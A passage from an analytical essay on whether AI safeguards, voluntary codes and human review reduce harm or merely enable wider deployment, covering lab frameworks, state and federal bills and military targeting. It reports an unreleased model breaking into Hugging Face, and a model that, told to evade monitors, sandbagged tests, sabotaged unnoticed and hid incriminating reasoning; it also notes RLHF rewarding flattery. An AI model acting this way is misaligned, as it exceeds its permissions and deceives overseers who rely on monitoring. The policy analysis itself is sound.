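| Green, cheap | 57% | 4.55 |

Policy support was lower after all three green shops, by 0.37 points (about 0.23 standard deviations) for the one with the usual prices. The rise in green consumption is less certain, since only the cheap green shop produced a statistically significant increase. The three green shops did not differ significantly from one another.

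The results don't fit moral licensing, an obvious explanation for the fall in policy support. Using the green shops rather than the conventional one did not make people see themselves as more environmentally friendly or feel more strongly that they were doing enough. People in whom those feelings grew supported climate policy more. These comparisons rely on a follow-up survey two months later, which about 40 percent of participants did not answer.

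The researchers did not preregister their analysis, so the result needs replication. Their measure also combines support for policy with willingness to spend money. Someone who would vote for strict limits on factories but did not want a higher electricity bill would have scored low on the last question.

### Evidence that voluntary action does not reduce support

Voluntary action can also increase support for a law. When a large company changes its practices, people may conclude that there was a problem worth fixing and that it can be fixed. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of company practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They found that announcing a change could raise public support for a law requiring the same practice, though the effect depended on people's politics. A later review, apparently referring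 to these studies, described the increase as moderate and largest among conservatives.

*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges to reduce plastic waste. The pledges made the company seem more moral and credible, but they did not significantly change support for a law on returning bottles for a deposit. The pledges also did not make participants more likely to follow Coca-Cola's position when they learned that the company supported or opposed the law.

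The second experiment covered neonic insecticides, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest drop in support for regulation. Participants were shown information about Walmart's voluntary efforts to protect bees, including an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about the efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with lower support for a law. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with higher support. The two effects largely offset each other.

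Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of an industry-wide programme. They found no significant change in support in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. This is the most direct reason to doubt that the original finding holds for ordinary voters. Kim and colleagues did not test activists and officials, so the question remains open for them.

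*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) reports evidence in the same direction from real political choices, in an experiment conducted in Switzerland shortly before a referendum on a climate law. Researchers offered some people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, then measured political donations and voting intentions. The offer did not reduce support for the law and may have increased it slightly. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. Donations and intentions for a forthcoming vote are better evidence of political behaviour than the ratings that followed the imaginary shops, so the fall in policy support in those ratings may not occur in actual campaigns.

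Voluntary action probably has little effect on what the general public wants from the law. It could still matter a great deal if it sways the few people who write laws or organise campaigns for them. Malhotra and colleagues' results for officials and activists are the best reason to think it might sway them.

### When states made the frameworks compulsory

Three American states now require the kind of safety frameworks that AI developers promised in Seoul in 2024, so companies' promises do not reliably head off laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72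 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

Even if voluntary frameworks failed to prevent state laws, they may have led legislators to settle for milder ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, notes that OpenAI once advocated licences for the most powerful models. It argues that the American government has since turned against regulation, but that an emerging consensus favours laws requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such laws are milder than licensing because a licensing authority can refuse to let a company release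 a model, while a duty to publish a framework leaves most decisions about its contents to the company.

Voluntary codes may also make regulation more likely. Legislators can more easily require what leading companies already do, because those companies have shown it is feasible and have less reason to oppose the requirement. The companies may even welcome a law that imposes the same costs on rivals that had promised nothing. Dana and Nadler cite earlier theoretical work in which companies exceed the legal minimum to bring about stricter rules that hurt their competitors. On this account, the states would have passed weaker laws, or none, if no developer had published a framework.

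The state laws fit both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what legislators would have done without the frameworks. A survey experiment could partly answer this by showing officials a real framework, then asking separately whether they support a duty to publish one and whether they support requiring a licence to release a model. If seeing the framework raised support for the duty and lowered support for the licence requirement, both explanations would be partly right.

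### The federal bills

Much of the federal debate in 2026 was about preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws. In June, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to ArcaMax, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported that it would also have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

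Companies that had already published frameworks would thus have accepted a duty that added little to what they already did, and states would have lost the power to require more. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed the clause on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". But Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups opposed the draft, as did civil society and labour, which suggests that part of the industry did not think the draft favoured it.

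In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set requirements for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports based on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) discusses the lack of consensus in the context of President Trump's continued opposition to regulation. That opposition is a simpler explanation for the delay than the companies' codes.

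By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, but none had become law. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

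These proposals go well beyond publishing frameworks, so voluntary safeguards have not persuaded every legislator that publication is enough. Bullock dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to the model, but officials also learned from the announcement how dangerous the model could be, and this seems to have increased the demand for regulation. A company that explains why it needs a safeguard can draw attention to the risk as well as to its own responsible conduct.

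### What companies tell legislators

Companies in older industries have cited their own codes when resisting stricter demands. Maxwell and colleagues refer to a 1990 article reporting that Union Carbide used Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, as a reason for refusing to adopt stricter environmental practices.

Public arguments about the federal AI bills have mostly not relied on the claim that companies' own safeguards make a law unnecessary. Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to protect Americans without undermining innovation, and the sponsors' summary promised uniform rules in place of a patchwork of state laws. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, the head of Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, called for a competitive market of independent verifiers. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI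 as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. The nearest AI parallel to Union Carbide is OpenAI's reply to the state attorneys general, which pointed to the company's protections for young users, but OpenAI was answering a lawsuit, not opposing a bill.

Companies may argue differently in private. A lobbyist can describe a safety framework in detail to a senator's staff, who may lack the time and expertise to check it. Kim and colleagues note that their experiments provide little evidence about whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible in such meetings. Coca-Cola's pledges did not help it persuade the public, but a legislator who depends on companies for technical advice might be easier to convince.

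## Safeguards as conditions for releasing AI models

Under most of the safety frameworks that three American states now require, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the developer may release it only with stated safeguards. Anthropic (2026), in a post about the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, calls such rules "conditional, or if-then, commitments". Under the original policy, for example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon needed stricter filters against misuse and better protection against theft.

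A rule that makes safeguards a condition for release blocks a model's release until the safeguards exist and permits it afterwards. It does not limit how many people then use the model or what they use it for. Engineers who finish a required filter may therefore be removing the last obstacle to a launch.

Whether a filter reduces harm depends on what the developer would have done without it. Suppose an unprotected model would help 20 attackers a year, and a filter stops 19 of them. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the filter cuts the number from 20 to 1. If the developer would have waited, the filter raises the number from 0 to 1. An outsider who thinks the developer was equally likely to do either should expect 10 attackers without the filter and 1 with it. The filter adds expected harm only if the chance that the developer would have waited is above 95 percent. This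 threshold equals the share of attackers the filter stops, so for a filter that stops 60 percent, it is 60 percent.

This calculation leaves out displaced harm and assumes the developer would wait forever. If the developer would have released the model anyway after four months, waiting avoids only four months of harm.

### What the rules say

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy models that reach High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". For models that reach Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release them. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", as OpenAI put it when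 it announced the revision.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, works similarly. Before publicly releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels", the company reviews a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptably low. Under both frameworks, the company that wants to sell the model also decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

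Anthropic saw an advantage in linking safeguards to sales. It hoped that requiring safeguards before it could launch models would push the growing company to develop those safeguards faster, and it reports that this worked. To meet its own standard, it developed more accurate filters for dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The prospect of a launch can motivate safety work that might otherwise have been delayed, but completing that work also leads to the model's release.

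### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, covered what would happen if safeguards were not ready. PC Gamer quotes its statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. The version in force from May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still committed the company not to train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

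The commitment to pause had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's footnotes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still thought the promise to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

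In February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise. It kept its existing protections and committed to maintaining them for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It turned stronger measures, including security good enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing a list of nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

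Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards that later thresholds would have required might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

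That last reason shows that an if-then rule has a third possible outcome. The developer can build the safeguard and release the model, fail to build it and wait, or decide that the condition was unrealistic and change it. Williams and Freund defend the change as more honest than keeping a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. They also say the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter post, describes the company more bluntly as "basically giving up on hard commitments".

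In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing" even when its policy didn't require it. If the company had failed to pause under its old promise, outsiders could have accused it of breaking that promise. They can't make that accusation when pausing is optional.

OpenAI had loosened its own rule a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The first change was smaller than it sounds because the 2023 rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with strong enough protections could already have qualified as medium. The second change was more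 significant because it let a competitor's release of a dangerous model count as a reason for OpenAI to release one.

### Training on human feedback

Developers were selling chatbots before most of them had a framework. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made those chatbots useful enough to sell, came from research on AI safety. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, described it in 2017 as a way to train systems on goals that are hard to write down. People compare two examples of the system's behavior and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to do whatever that model scores highly. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

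The method suited language models because a raw model only continues a text, so it may follow a question with more questions. In 2022, OpenAI reported on InstructGPT, a family of models trained with human feedback to follow instructions. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). That November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, and competitors hurried to release their own chatbots.

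Critics within the safety community argue that RLHF did more to speed up the industry than to make AI safe. It turned an awkward research tool into a popular product, which brought in investment and left less time to solve harder problems. It also made models look better behaved without proving that they would stay that way once they became too capable for people to judge their work.

Christiano defended research on RLHF in a 2023 essay. He thought RLHF had contributed little to the commercial success of AI by then, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would have adopted something like RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He argued that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt. The original purpose of the research was to prepare for supervising AI on work that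 people can't easily check, and he thought researchers had to get the simple version working first. But he did not claim that every improvement in RLHF was progress in safety.

The InstructGPT results partly support both sides. People already preferred models trained only to imitate human-written answers over GPT-3, which supports Christiano, but training on human feedback (RLHF) improved the models further. RLHF therefore probably hastened a product that would have arrived anyway, though nobody knows by how much. Its effect on harm per use is also mixed. Developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also teach them to flatter users, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

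RLHF is an imperfect example of a safeguard that justifies wider release, because it increased use mainly by making the product better. Many people would have used a chatbot that answered their questions even if they had never heard that its training came from safety research. A filter that only blocks dangerous answers doesn't make the product more useful to ordinary users, so if use grows after a developer adds one, it is more likely because the filter reassured people or helped get the model approved for release.

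### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied its stricter set of protections, known as ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did so as a precaution, because it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them but could not rule this out. The protections included tighter security for the model's weights, and filters that checked users' questions and the model's answers and blocked material that could help someone make weapons capable of causing mass casualties.

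The safeguards were ready at launch, and there is no public sign that Anthropic held the model back for long. Its policy at the time required it to wait if they weren't ready, so if it would have followed that policy, the filters made the release possible. They may also have prevented more harm than they allowed, because the model's possible danger lay mostly in a narrow subject that most users never ask about. A filter can block much of that subject while leaving nearly all ordinary uses intact.

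The condition also became slightly easier to meet just before it first applied. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended the security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The old text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and such insiders are very hard to stop, but the launch might not have met the previous standard.

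A threshold for AI systems that could do the work of a junior researcher changed in a similar way. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one year. The old condition therefore disappeared just as models were approaching it, though the timing does not prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it.

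### ChatGPT's adult mode

Safeguards can also allow new uses of a model that is already on sale. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive because of concerns about users' mental health. He said that OpenAI had since reduced the serious problems and had new tools, so it could "safely relax" the restrictions in most cases. He added that from December, as it introduced age checks more fully, the company would also allow erotica for verified adults.

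Altman's post is an unusually direct example of a developer citing a safeguard as a reason to loosen restrictions. It included no estimate of how much harm the new tools prevented. Later that month, OpenAI estimated that a model update had cut unsuitable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. By those figures, the number of sensitive conversations would have to grow roughly three- to fivefold before the number of unsuitable replies returned to its old level. A warmer, less restricted chatbot might attract more such conversations, but OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it did.

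OpenAI postponed the adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026 while it worked on age prediction, software that estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18. In March it postponed the launch again, saying that other work had a higher priority, and by September the feature had no launch date.

OpenAI first delayed the feature because it thought the safeguard was not ready, which is what an if-then rule would require, even though no published framework covered erotica. The later delay is harder to interpret, because a company may also shelve a feature that is controversial or not worth the engineers' time. If age prediction was holding up the launch, caution was justified, because in the tests of ChatGPT's teen protections, accounts registered to adults kept the adult version even after the user claimed to be 13. A better age check would protect children who already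 use ChatGPT, and it would also give OpenAI grounds to launch a product that some of them would try to access.

### A model rated Critical

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI decided that another forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy next. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, and many experiments with Astra were waiting until they could move to more secure computers.

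OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the August decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and confirms the Critical rating. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Before launching Astra, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would at first be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and that a programme for defenders would follow. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on several protections. It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and to be more cautious with users OpenAI had flagged as risky. It also monitored all of the model's tool use for actions the user had not authorised.

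There is evidence that some of this worked. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, the total number of flags would rise only if people gave Astra more than twice as many such tasks (a break-even factor of 2). This is possible, because Astra also powers "dots", always-on agents described in an appendix that OpenAI (2026) added to the model's safety documentation in late September. An agent that runs all day can take many more actions than a person typing requests, and OpenAI has not published how the number of actions has changed.

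Monitoring, one of the safeguards, also became less dependable as the model improved. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's actions and internal activity, but they also rely partly on the reasoning it writes before it acts. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. Still, monitoring was among the reasons for considering the release safe, and it was weaker than before in OpenAI's own tests.

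The UK's AI Security Institute tested the capabilities that safeguards have to contain. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Sol had never done so. The newer model's median cost was $168. The network had no deliberately planted way in, but it also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

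The Institute ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off, so the results do not show that a member of the public could do the same. They support the Critical rating and show how much depends on the safeguards. If those safeguards fail, an attacker might get the abilities of a skilled intruder for the price of a hotel room, far more help than a weak model would give if its filter failed.

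OpenAI's framework provided little guidance on what "sufficiently minimized" meant for such a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. By August 2026 OpenAI was revising the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it released its first Critical model while the rules for such models were changing. Several of the measures it announced that month raised its standards, but outsiders had no list of required safeguards, fixed in advance, to check the release against.

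The release may also have reduced harm. OpenAI argued in August that advanced models should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. When a defender uses Astra to repair a flaw, attackers using other models can't exploit it. No public figures yet compare the repairs with the attacks.

### Anthropic waits for better filters

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, describes several delays. In the most relevant one, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. "We found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, Amodei wrote. The company also limited its own employees'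 use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Separately, Anthropic postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

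The release pause matches the if-then rule exactly. Anthropic held back finished models, named the missing safeguard, and implied that it would release the models once the safeguard was good enough. An engineer who improves the filters therefore brings that release closer. Amodei evidently approves of this arrangement. According to CyberScoop, he favours a law that would block the training and deployment of new models until developers have matching safeguards, because it would give companies an incentive to build safer technology.

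The outcome of this pause isn't known yet, but Anthropic had done something similar before. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and let only a small group of cyber defence partners use them. It made models of that class generally available in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes Amodei's estimate of what Anthropic gave up by waiting: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

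### Whether developers are holding back

In Trammell's model, safety work backfires only if risk is already holding developers back, which he doubted in 2024. By late 2026, there is much better evidence that risk is holding back two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has had finished models that it would not release generally until a particular filter improved, and OpenAI had its largest planned run of one kind on hold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at both companies worried about unreleased models and thought some might be too powerful ever to release.

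If these accounts are right, a better safeguard could allow much wider deployment all at once. The Mythos-class models went from a few partners to the general public in one step, much as the school's chatbot went from fifty pupils to a thousand. A similar jump was unlikely in 2023, when a developer that improved a filter usually had no finished model that could be released as a result.

The main counterargument is that the waits have been short. Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for about four months, and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after it first suspected a Critical rating. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the steps go in the right direction but not nearly far enough. His group,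 the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model in the meantime.

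Those estimates concern the pace of research, but the same reasoning applies to release. If competition would have forced Anthropic to release its models by the autumn, having safeguards ready in June brought the release forward by only a few months, and the safeguards kept preventing misuse long after that. Waiting also prevents less harm when attackers can use a rival's model instead. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. An attacker who could use GLM-5.3 would have gained little from an unprotected Mythos. The June release could therefore have increased the danger most between June and October, when attackers had fewer alternatives.

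Companies also have reasons to describe a delay as caution, which is more flattering than admitting that a model is expensive to run or does not work well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice because of circumstances that are not obvious. But the Mythos delay is hard to explain as public relations alone, since Anthropic gave up months of sales to the general public while competitors were catching up.

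The evidence suggests that missing safeguards now delay the release of the most capable models at Anthropic and, for shorter periods, at OpenAI. For those models, an improved filter is likely to bring the release forward by weeks or months. The earlier release adds harm only if the filter lets through more misuse during that time than it prevents afterwards. A filter that stops nearly all misuse probably wouldn't add harm, but a weak one that merely satisfies the company's own reviewers might. There is little sign of similar restraint at developers such as xAI and DeepSeek, which failed the latest AI Safety Index. If they would release a model with or without a filter, adding one can only help, unless it reassures people into using the model more.

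An unreleased model can still do harm. Developers use their unreleased models for their own research, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. A rule that blocks only public release would not have prevented that break-in. The safeguards that OpenAI added in August apply during training and testing, so they may reduce harm even if they also allow a launch.

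## Human review as a reason to approve high-stakes uses

Courts, welfare offices and armies often accept AI on the condition that a person makes the final decision. A head teacher who would never let software report a family to social services might still let it recommend reports to a teacher. The teacher might notice a mistake or have information about the family that the software lacks, and she is accountable for the report. The condition also costs little to meet, because the software doesn't have to change and the person is usually on the payroll already.

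How much protection this gives depends on what the reviewer does. Suppose the software is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes but also overturns a share b of its correct recommendations. The share of wrong decisions is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)b.

If the software is wrong 10 percent of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes but overturns one in ten of its correct recommendations raises the error rate to 14 percent. She lowers the error rate only if she overturns fewer than about 5.6 percent of the correct recommendations. That limit falls as the software gets more accurate, to about 1 percent when the software is wrong 2 percent of the time.

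### What the rules require

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal system is likely to have a high impact. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Washington State requires this when its agencies use facial recognition for important decisions.

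Green argued that none of these rules reliably protects people. An agency can get around a restriction on fully automated decisions by having someone approve every recommendation without reading it. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, have frequently overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial. Calling a stricter decision a mistake is partly a value judgment, but it is harder to defend the judges for often being harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

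None of the documents defined "meaningful" review, and the usual ways of achieving it can backfire. In some experiments, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its errors.

Green concluded that rules requiring human review legitimise flawed tools by giving officials and the public a false sense of security. The clearest example is a 2016 case, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but it let judges consider the scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green pointed out that the program is useless if it never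 changes a sentence, but if it does, it raises the concerns the court was trying to settle. The case is unusually good evidence that human review legitimises such tools, because the court itself made judges' discretion a condition of using the scores. It does not show how many sentences COMPAS went on to change, or whether those sentences were worse.

Green would keep reviewers but make agencies justify a tool before adopting it. An agency would have to show in writing that the use violates no fundamental rights, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement. It would also have to test how people work with the algorithm, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use it, and could go ahead only if their decisions improved. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. In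 Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments similarly need the City Council's approval to use surveillance technology.

A short test could still make reviewers look more effective than they would be over time. Drivers in the four-week trial of driving assistance became less attentive as it went on, and officials might too. That is a good reason for agencies to keep monitoring reviewers after adoption, as Green also demanded. Green also warned that effective review could make an unjust tool harder to oppose, since critics could no longer point to its mistakes.

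### When reviewers catch mistakes

Some reviewers do catch errors, and Green cites an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who screen calls about child neglect see a score that predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied calls for which a technical fault had produced wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Callers had probably told them things that were not in the software's data.

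Radiologists did much worse in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 of them 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent. Unlike the staff in Allegheny County, they were looking at the same image as the supposed AI, so they had no separate information to check its advice against.

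Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results on tasks where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. This is a problem for human review as a safeguard, because agencies usually buy an algorithm believing that it outperforms their staff. But a team that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than people did before they had it.

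Reviewers defer less to an algorithm if they have to make a preliminary decision before they see its advice. Green considers this approach promising, but it takes longer. When Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021, participants gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most. An agency that adopted AI to save time would be tempted to drop such designs.

### Who takes the blame

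A reviewer who prevents no mistakes can still be useful to an organisation by taking the blame for them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator nearest an automated system instead protects the technology, by absorbing the blame.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and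 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The driver had been looking down before the crash, so there was some basis for the blame. But Uber's engineers and managers had chosen a design that depended on someone staying alert with almost nothing to do. The driver's presence also didn't fully protect Uber, which had to suspend its tests. Elish also describes accidents in which the manufacturer was blamed, such as the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine in the 1980s. Those overdoses became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the machine's software. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines before anyone has investigated it.

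### Maven and the school in Minab

The stakes of human review are highest in war. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources to help the US military identify targets and choose weapons. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

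That is one target every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had much longer for each one, because many people can work at once and the military had selected some targets before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

Speed can therefore raise harm per use as well as the number of uses. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets a day, 2 percent of them wrong, and reviewers catch four in five of the wrong ones. An average of 0.4 wrong strikes a day get through. If the system proposes 1,000 targets a day and the same reviewers, now rushed, catch only half of the wrong ones, ten get through. A tenfold increase in targets has led to 25 times as many wrong strikes.

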